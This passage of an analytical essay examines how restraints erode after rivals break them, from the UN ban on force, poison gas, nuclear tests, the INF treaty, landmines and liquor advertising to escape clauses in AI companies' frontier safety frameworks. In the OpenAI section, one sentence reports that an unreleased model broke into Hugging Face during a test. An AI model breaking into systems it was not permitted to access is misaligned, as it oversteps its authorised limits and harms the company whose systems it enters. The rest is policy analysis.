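| What it costs | Violators lose money, trade or standing | Nobody pays anything |
| How long it lasts | Breaches are isolated and compliance returns | Breaches go on for years and others copy them |

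The Nicaragua judgment provides a test based on what violators say, and the Commission's reliance on implied consent explains why silence counts. *When Constitutional Rules May No Longer Be Law* (Dehn, 2018) gives a reason to look at the consequences violators face. It argues that a rule among equals stays law only if they keep recognising it and keep acting against violations, with responses ranging from compensation claims to public condemnation. A violator that pays compensation may even strengthen the rule. The Opinio Juris post suggests that rich countries sometimes break trade rules and accept the penalty, and raises the question of how this affects the duty to keep treaties. One reader replied that drivers who speed every day and pay their fines are affirming the speed limit.

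On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and flew them to New York to face narco-terrorism charges. Few international lawyers thought this was lawful, but it is harder to say whether it also weakened Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force between states.

The United States acknowledged the raid in its statement to the Security Council, calling it law enforcement rather than claiming an exception to the Charter. According to Alexianu, the American ambassador to the UN mentioned self-defence in a television interview, apparently in passing. Rouven Diekjobst, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), contrasts this with the invasion of Iraq, for which the American and British governments at least offered a weak legal argument based on old Security Council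 resolutions. As recently as 2025, the United States sent the Council a letter claiming self-defence for its strikes on Iran. After the Caracas raid, Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, came close to openly rejecting the prohibition on the use of force when he said that the world is "governed by strength".

The evidence on protest is more favorable to the rule. Alexianu cites a compilation that lists 119 states as critical, 46 reactions as mixed or neutral, and 25 as supportive. None of the supporters defended the raid as lawful. The Greek prime minister said that it was not the time to comment on legality. Diekjobst, writing twelve days after the raid, found that the most common response was apparent indifference, and noted that neither the European Union nor the African Union had named the United States as having broken the law. The two accounts may differ partly because a joint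 statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, condemned the raid. A state can go on record as protesting through such a statement without risking anything itself.

The United States seems to have faced only minor consequences over Venezuela. It can veto any Security Council sanctions, and the governments that objected mostly did so only in words. Russia has a veto too, and War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, points out that trade with countries outside the West has softened the consequences of its invasion of Ukraine. Even so, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves, and no government did anything comparable to the United States.

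A single raid would count for little, but eight weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* reports that international lawyers broadly agreed the attack was illegal, while many governments reacted mildly or even supported it. Some of that mildness reflected hostility to Iran and Iran's own unlawful response. Terry's *The Abandonment of the Ban on the Use of Force* dates the ban's decline much earlier, to Western interventions in the late 1990s whose example Russia and others then followed. If he is right, the breaches have been accumulating for more than 25 years.

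Alexianu concluded in March that the content of the rule was intact, and this seems right. A breach can create a new exception only if the violator claims one and others accept it, and the United States gave its supporters no legal claim to accept. But he also noted that a state that has stopped arguing in legal terms is harder to restrain with them. He warned that the rule's status could change quickly if governments accepted further violations as lawful or imitated them. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, had already urged the world to do more than mourn the postwar legal order if it was dissolving.

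### What a count misses, and what an excuse hides

Glennon's theory holds that a rule stops binding after enough breaches. He has written that "at some point, the balance tips", but nobody can say how many breaches that takes. It is also unclear what to count. The UN has 193 members, which makes 18,528 pairs of states. If thirty pairs fought unlawfully in a year, more than 99.8% of pairs would still have complied. Yet all five permanent members of the Security Council have used force abroad in ways that other governments condemned as illegal, so if we counted only those five states, the compliance rate would be zero.

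Dehn thinks the test should be how the permanent members behave, since only they can make the Council enforce the Charter. This test would give a definite answer, but it would also let five governments abolish a rule that protects the other 188. Glennon's alternatives are also too stark, because repeated breaches may only narrow a rule, for example by adding an exception for humanitarian intervention. Some scholars believe this has happened, and others deny it.

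Henkin's approach has the opposite problem. Wars that didn't happen are poor evidence for a legal rule, because governments also avoid war out of fear, poverty or good sense. Glennon compares this to a city council ordering residents to brush their teeth every day. Most of them will comply, but they would have brushed their teeth without the order.

The Nicaragua test looks mainly at what violators and other states say, so a rule can remain formally in force long after it has stopped restraining anyone who wants to break it, as long as violators keep offering excuses and others keep objecting. By that test, the 2003 invasion of Iraq confirmed the ban on force, because the invaders cited Security Council resolutions, while the much smaller raid on Caracas did more to undermine it. That may be correct as a statement about the rule, even though the rule did not protect Iraqis from the invasion.

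## What happened to earlier restraints after a rival broke them

A rule can remain legally in force and still restrain nobody, so this section looks at what the other parties did after a breach. The five restraints below had very different outcomes. Two were weapons bans with many members, two were agreements among a few nuclear powers, and the last was a promise by American whisky companies not to advertise on air.

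### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899 the European powers promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French lines. German officials could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain and France condemned the attack and soon used gas themselves. By 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

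The Geneva Protocol of 1925 removed the loophole by banning the use of gas in war however an army delivered it. The treaty did not stop states from making or storing gas, and it set up no inspections, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains. Many governments, including France, the Soviet Union and Britain, joined on terms like those quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), under which a state "shall cease to be bound" towards any state whose armed forces, or whose allies' forces, break the Protocol. These conditions made the Protocol, in practice, a promise not to use gas first.

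Italy broke the Geneva Protocol in 1935 by dropping mustard gas on Ethiopia, which had no gas to retaliate with. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but excluded oil and lifted the sanctions in 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. By 1939 two powers had used gas and had faced little punishment, and most European governments expected gas attacks on their cities.

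Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Britain and Germany exchanged assurances in September 1939 that they would respect the Geneva Protocol. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities, and a year later Roosevelt promised that the United States would use it only if an enemy did so first. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies knew nothing about, but one of its leading chemists told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too. The restraint nearly failed several times. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the leak killed dozens of people. The Allies kept the cause quiet, partly so that Germany would not think they were about to use gas. In July 1944 Churchill asked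 his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they talked him out of it. The restraint protected no one away from the battlefield, and in the same years the Nazis murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

Iraq broke the ban again in the 1980s, in its war with Iran. UN experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent in 1984, but the Security Council did not blame Iraq by name until 1986, and several governments kept supporting it. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians. Other governments reacted seriously only after the war. In January 1989 they met in Paris and reaffirmed the Protocol. BNB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925* links that conference to the gas attacks of the war. Four years after the conference, governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature. It bans possession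 as well as use, provides for inspections, and binds its members "never under any circumstances" to use such weapons, whatever an enemy does. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the older Protocol.

Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. It denied responsibility, but after the United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped to broker a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria then continued to use chlorine, and it used sarin again in 2017. The United States bombed Syrian targets that year and, with Britain and France, in 2018. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The ban did little to protect Syrians, but Syria never claimed a right to use gas, and no other government claimed one because Syria had used it.

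### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. They had made matching announcements but had no treaty. The Western pause began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union set off bombs on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off for the time being. His response resembled generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that sometimes forgives a defection. The Soviet tests stopped, and the pause lasted almost three years.

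On 13 February 1960 France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert. It carried out three more tests by April 1961. Neither superpower resumed testing straight away, but Soviet diplomats began to warn that France was testing for the benefit of its NATO allies. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume testing and gave the French tests as one of its reasons. It set off the first bomb two days later and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest ever detonated. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so the French tests look much more like an excuse than a cause.

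Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on 3 September by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests, which would need no inspectors because other countries could detect the fallout. Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September and atmospheric testing the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

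In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. By August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the original three never tested there again. American retaliation may have helped persuade Moscow that it would gain nothing from an endless race. The missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth explain the treaty equally well, and its timing is consistent with all three explanations.

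### The INF missile treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. After that, each had to rely on its own intelligence, which it could not make public without revealing its sources and methods.

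In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this, and eventually said that the missile's range was just under the treaty's limit. It also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years while it confronted Russian officials in private, called meetings of the treaty's commission, and in 2017 began research on a similar missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not test one. Russia still deployed the 9M729.

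On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing a material breach by Russia, and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. The notice period formally gave Russia a last chance to comply. But American officials had also complained for years that the treaty limited their ability to counter China, which had never joined and had built a large arsenal of missiles in the banned range. A rival's breach gives a government in that position an opportunity as well as a problem, so Moscow had little reason to believe that giving up its missile would keep the United States in the treaty.

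Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2024 the United States took a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines for an exercise and agreed with Germany to station others there. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that the moratorium was over and blamed the American deployments. The restraint is gone, and each government can blame the other for ending it.

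### Landmines

Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russia therefore broke no promise under the convention when it mined vast areas of Ukraine after 2022. Finland joined in 2012 even though Russia had not, and destroyed about a million mines over the next few years.

In March 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to leave the Ottawa Treaty, and Finland followed two weeks later. Each gave the required six months' notice. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* examines why Finland changed its mind. It mentions political shifts in the United States and Finland and Finland's demographic and economic situation, but gives most weight to new assessments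 of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Russia had never joined the treaty, but Finnish planners now thought mines would be more useful in a war against it.

*Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. That is roughly the number it destroyed. The headline questions whether Finland can credibly advocate a new arms agreement on AI when it has just left an existing one. Campaigners have protested too. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026) warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections, and *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) describes a letter to the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and foreign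 ministers opposing the Finnish and Polish purchases. This criticism did not change the five governments' decisions to leave.

Ukraine was in a harder position because, under the convention, a member that is at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to hold members to the ban when they would be most tempted to drop it. In 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The strict exit rule did not prevent Ukraine's departure, but it did ensure that Ukraine could not present it as lawful without dispute.

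The ban has not collapsed. About 160 states remain in it, including Norway, which also borders Russia. FOI expects Sweden's strict reading of the convention to complicate its close military cooperation with Finland. But the states that left were among the few members with a pressing military reason to want mines. A member with no hostile neighbour gives up little by staying, so its continued membership is weak evidence that the rule would hold if tested.

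### Liquor advertisements

American distillers agreed in 1936 to keep their advertisements off the radio, and in 1948 they extended the promise to television. No law required this. Brewers and winemakers made no such promise, and by the 1990s spirits had been losing ground to beer and wine for years. In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas.

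Everybody could see Seagram's breach, and President Clinton publicly criticised it. The distillers' trade association had no real means of punishing a member that large, and many of its other members wanted to advertise too. On 7 November, five months after the Texas advertisement, its board voted to repeal the ban for everyone, ending a restraint that had lasted sixty years on radio. The association argued that beer, wine and spirits all contain alcohol, and that the old code had put its members at an unfair disadvantage. It could have made this argument at any time since 1936, but Seagram's breach made keeping the promise pointless for the others.

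Yet for years afterwards ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC refused to carry spirits advertisements. They earned a great deal from beer advertising and did not want Congress to start asking about alcohol on television in general. NBC began accepting spirits advertisements in December 2001 but stopped three months later, after members of Congress and doctors protested. Cable channels and local stations were meanwhile running them, and the big networks gradually did the same over the next decade or so. In 2023 Crown Royal, by then under another owner, advertised during the Super Bowl.

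### What larger studies found

Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, compared three restraints from the period between the world wars: the limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the norm against bombing civilians, and the ban on gas. He assessed how specific each norm was, how long it had lasted, and how widely governments accepted it. These qualities explained which restraints held in the Second World War less well than the organisational culture of each country's armed forces, meaning their settled ideas about how to fight and win.

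The submarine rules were at least as precise as the gas ban, but the German navy had long regarded the submarine as a weapon against trade and broke them within months, as the judges at Dönitz's trial later found. Britain's navy had planned mainly around fleets and was much less prepared for this kind of war, but its air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. On the night of 24 August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake, and British bombers attacked Berlin the next night. Armies on both sides disliked gas because it slowed their advances and was hard to control. An accident is more likely to set off retaliation if the injured side already wants to use the weapon.

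Legro's result is persuasive for these three restraints, but it is hard to distinguish an armed force's culture from its judgement of what works. Gas was also the weapon for which both sides had made the most visible preparations to retaliate. A paper presented at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs offers another explanation, which goes back to the First World War. According to the paper, people condemned both gas and submarines as barbaric, but only the attempts to ban gas succeeded afterwards. It attributes this partly to wartime rhetoric and to long public campaigns against gas.

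The political scientist James Morrow tested the effect of a rival's breach on a much larger set of wars. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007), he concluded that states enforce these laws mainly through reciprocity, which is stronger if both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow (2009) describes his method in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. He and his assistants split each war between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, into pairs of enemies and graded how each side treated the other in nine areas, such as gas, prisoners, bombing and the wounded. Where they had evidence, they found full compliance in 41% of cases, high compliance in 32%, low compliance in 21%, and open disregard of the rules in 6%.

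Enemies usually behaved about equally well or badly. Of 533 pairs of grades, 290 (54%) were identical, and only 38 were more than one level apart. Perhaps 30 to 40% would have matched by chance if the two sides' conduct were unrelated. Ratification of the treaty by both sides made full compliance only slightly more likely, but it made their responses to each other's violations 28% to 162% stronger than in other combinations of ratification.

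The area of law mattered as much as the enemy's conduct. Compliance was best on gas and worst on the treatment of civilians, a difference of about one whole level. Morrow attributes this to the fact that a soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders but can't use gas unless his commanders have issued it. When individual soldiers can easily break a rule, the enemy cannot tell whether their government intended the breach, which is the problem of noise again. This suggests that a restraint is safer when breaking it requires a decision by senior leaders.

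Some of Morrow's other findings give less reason to hope that good drafting will preserve a rule. When both sides had ratified a treaty, they responded as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to clear ones, although only ten cases in that group were doubtful. Non-democracies that had attached a reservation to a treaty broke it somewhat more often than those that had not, while reservations made no significant difference for democracies. Among states able to retaliate, hardly any kept their restraint against an enemy that frequently committed major violations. Morrow found seven exceptions, all concerning the treatment of wounded soldiers.

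Morrow's grades cover whole wars, so they show that enemies' records are correlated, but not which side broke the rules first. He used statistical methods to allow for this and for how intense each war was, but both sides can become brutal for reasons that no data set records. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book that Morrow built on this work, repeats the book's most striking example. About 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps in the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Morrow stresses that the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaty on prisoners. Germany's plans to conquer the East and starve much of its population seem at least as important.

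Chilton also notes that if states comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, it is hard to explain why any of them would keep a treaty that provides a public good, such as a stable climate. The same difficulty applies to AI safety commitments, which in this respect are more like climate treaties than the rules on prisoners.

In *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012), Panke and Petersohn argue that a norm starts to decline when breaches go unpunished and others copy them, and that it declines quickly when circumstances are changing quickly. The submarine rules collapsed early in a world war, while the norm against hiring mercenaries weakened over decades. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), which covers six further cases, they found that when a norm is not part of a system of international negotiations, challengers attack it by simply not complying. Where such a system exists,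 a dissatisfied state can ask for changes there. The pledges that AI companies made at the White House and in Seoul have no such standing forum.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject much of this. They re-examined four supposedly dead norms, including those on submarines and mercenaries, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them, or that they had become obsolete along with the practice they governed. They argue that norms sit inside larger structures of rules, so a norm can survive long periods of non-compliance and reappear later in another form. The gas ban fits this well, since it was stronger in 1997 than before Iraq broke it. But they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form, and that standard is very hard to meet. It may be the right standard for a historian of international law, but it is little help in predicting whether a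 company will withhold a dangerous model next spring, since a norm that counts as alive may not restrain anyone for decades.

How people argue about a norm may be a better early sign of its erosion than how often they break it. Deitelhoff (2013), using the whaling ban as one example, distinguishes disputes about whether a norm applies to a particular case from more damaging disputes about whether it should exist, much as the Nicaragua judgment does. For three decades Japan caught whales under an exemption for scientific research, and so still accepted the ban in principle. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling. Its catch then fell by about half, even though it no longer accepted the ban.

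### Which features go with survival

| Restraint | Breach easy to see? | Gain from copying the breach | Who else could say no | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Usually, though often denied | Small against an enemy that could reply | Inspectors, from 1997 | A stricter ban |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Yes, if above ground | Large | Nobody | A partial treaty two years later |
| INF missiles | No, after inspections ended | Large | Nobody | Nothing |
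| Landmines | Yes | Large only near Russia | Nobody | About 160 members |
| Liquor advertisements | At once | Large | The television networks | The networks' own refusal, for some years |

All five restraints drew a fairly clear line. Everyone knew what counted as a nuclear test, a landmine or a whisky advertisement, and even the INF dispute was more about the facts of one missile than the meaning of the treaty. Clarity therefore can't explain why only some of the restraints survived, which agrees with Legro. It probably helps earlier, because without a clear line the parties can't agree that a breach has happened.

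Being able to see a breach helps parties who want to preserve a restraint, but not parties who have been waiting for a reason to leave it. The 1963 treaty covered exactly the tests that rivals could detect from a distance, and it has held. The INF Treaty got into trouble after its inspections ended. But the distillers saw Seagram's breach immediately, and it only made them start their own repeal sooner.

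The cases differ most clearly in how much others stood to gain by copying the breach. Once one distiller advertised on television, the others lost sales by staying off it. Finland's planners decided that landmines would slow a Russian attack. By contrast, an army that used gas against a well-prepared enemy could expect retaliation in kind and little lasting advantage. That deterrent was missing when the victim couldn't retaliate, as in Ethiopia, at Halabja and near Damascus.

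Outsiders can preserve a restraint after the parties to it give it up. The television networks kept refusing liquor advertising for years after the distillers had abandoned their own restraint, and this may have worked because the networks were acting in their own interest. Their refusal still eroded once cable offered another way to reach viewers, so a second gatekeeper protects a restraint only as long as nobody can bypass it. The threat of American air strikes got Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not make it comply.

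Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and five restraints can cover at most five of them. The features also tend to occur together, since governments tend to accept inspections for weapons they don't much want. All five cases are well known and involve a conspicuous defection, so restraints that quietly lapsed, or that nobody tried to break, are missing. Whether a restraint appears to have failed can also depend on when it is judged. An observer in the summer of 1962 would have counted the test moratorium as a complete failure, and one in the spring of 1988 might have said much the same about the ban on gas.

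## Escape clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

Some AI companies' frontier safety frameworks contain escape clauses, which state the conditions that would release the company from a commitment. Many of the governments that renounced poison gas in 1925 set similar conditions in advance. Because a company can use such a clause without breaking its commitment, how much the commitment constrains the company depends on the clause's conditions.

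### OpenAI's clause

The most detailed clause is section 4.3 of the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasoned that such a system could raise the risk of severe harm everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. It defined severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

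If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area of capability. For example, a rival's weak biology safeguards would not allow OpenAI to lower its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

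These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A group of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, praised the new structure but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. This omission also weakens the promise to stay stricter than the rival, since comparing two sets of safeguards requires some measure of how well each one works.

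Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without anybody invoking section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the baseline risk from other companies' models is one factor the advisory group considers when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions of section 4.3 do not apply there, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release can change how OpenAI responds to the danger, but it can't make OpenAI's model count as less dangerous.

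It is not clear whether the clause, section 4.3, will survive the rewrite of the framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level and to an unreleased model's break-in, during a test, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither cause involved a rival's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 1 September 2026 it rated Astra Critical under the existing version. Four weeks later, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before frontier training runs continue. Whether section 4.3 survives matters more now than in 2025 because it covers Critical systems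 as well as High ones, and OpenAI now has a model rated Critical.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, might limit any use of the clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk, and the rule has no exception for what rivals do. The framework also covers much smaller harms, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It could therefore still require a safeguard that OpenAI had relaxed under section 4.3. But OpenAI sets the acceptable levels and can amend the framework, although California requires it to publish material changes and its reasons for them.

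### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a narrow exception. Williams and Freund quote it as applying only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped, and only if AI would be useful in stopping it. Anthropic could therefore loosen its restrictions to defend against such a threat, but not to keep up with a competitor.

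Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent measures. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor or close to causing a catastrophe. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with the same sentence. Few readers would have noticed the exception to this commitment, because it was in a footnote.

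Anthropic also changed its rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the rules extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Like Hungary in the Danube dispute, Anthropic acted before the situation it feared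 had happened, though it had no treaty partner.

The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry matters most for a model that could automate the work of top research teams. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against even the best-resourced thieves, including government-backed ones. Its own plans cover ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic withdrew its promise to add the strongest safeguards even if other companies do not, but it did not lower any safeguard it already had.

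An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The last row of the table describes the situation the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
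| One competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to copy | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one close competitor is careless | None to delay |

The situation Anthropic's duty doesn't cover, in which some competitors are careful and others aren't, is probably the most likely one. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful. All four will be careful only about 41% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one is not, which releases Anthropic from its duty to match the careful ones.

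The new policy also changes what happens when the facts are unclear. Under the old policy, safeguards stayed high unless Anthropic concluded that a rival was careless. Now the more demanding safeguards apply only if Anthropic has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, or clear evidence that it is well ahead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases the new policy lets it carry on without the more demanding safeguards.

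Anthropic has revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times. The latest revision, version 3.4 (2026), took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Most of the revisions are small. One, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. Another gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews.

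The first two commitments in the table depend on the definition of "highly capable", which has changed more than once. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, a model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused progress to double compared with the fastest sustained rate seen without it. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. The company will not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic can therefore postpone the competitive commitments by revising this definition, without changing the appendix.

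Anthropic has tightened its framework in one respect by adding rules for using the marginal risk argument, the claim that its own system adds little danger because rivals' systems already pose it. If the company judges that the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. OpenAI's clause has no condition that limits management's control over the decision as much.

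### Clauses without conditions

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also stated that the company's adoption of the measures described might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This clause is broader than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because it doesn't specify what a rival must do to trigger it or how far Google DeepMind could then relax its measures.

Meta's framework of the same month included the comparison with rivals in its definition of danger. Its highest risk level, at which Meta would stop development, covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model would fall below that level, so Meta would have no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce. OpenAI said Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which risks to track, but OpenAI avoids this problem by using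 a fixed comparison with 2021.

### How the clauses compare with countermeasures

International law also lets a party stop performing because of what somebody else did, but on much stricter terms.

| Condition | Countermeasures | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior breach | The other state must have broken a duty | None. The rival need only lack comparable safeguards | None. The rival may only be close to a threshold | None. The lower level is the default |
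| Proof | A state that is wrong commits a breach itself | "Rigorously confirm", as judged by OpenAI | Anthropic's own forecast | Needed to raise safeguards, not to keep them low |
| Notice | A demand, a warning and an offer to negotiate | Public acknowledgement | A case to the US government | A published risk report |
| Proportionality | In keeping with the injury | Same area only, and stricter than the rival | No stated limit | Approval by board and trust if marginal risk is central |
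| Aim | To make the other state comply | None stated | To obtain regulation | To encourage regulation |
| End | When the other state complies | None stated | None stated | The higher level applies only while its conditions last |
| Third parties | Duties to them continue | No meaningful rise in overall risk | No stated limit | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because a state that takes countermeasures breaks a binding duty, while a company that uses an escape clause relies on an exception it announced from the start. The reservations to the 1925 gas treaty are a closer match, and most of them had no notice period or end date either. But an army that answered gas with gas hurt the army that had used it first. If an AI company responds to a careless rival by relaxing its own safeguards, the rival loses at most a competitive advantage,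 and the added danger falls on everyone else.

The prospect of losing its advantage could still deter a rival, but the rival would have to know what would trigger the company's response and what would end it. None of the clauses requires the company to tell the rival anything before acting. OpenAI says it "could" adjust its safeguards, which is too vague to deter a rival much.

The clauses don't require a breach, so they apply equally to a rival that broke a promise and one that never made any. A company using such a clause doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a promise, so no rival has a promise to return to. The lack of an end date makes this worse, because OpenAI's text does not oblige the company to restore its own safeguards even if the rival adopts excellent ones a month later.

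A company that wants to do less can also revise its framework, which is easier than using its escape clause. In April 2025, when OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements, the company also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the removal under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It did not have to confirm anything about a rival or show that its remaining safeguards were stricter than anyone's. Anthropic also rewrote its policy instead of using its 2024 clause.

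### Five companies with the same clause

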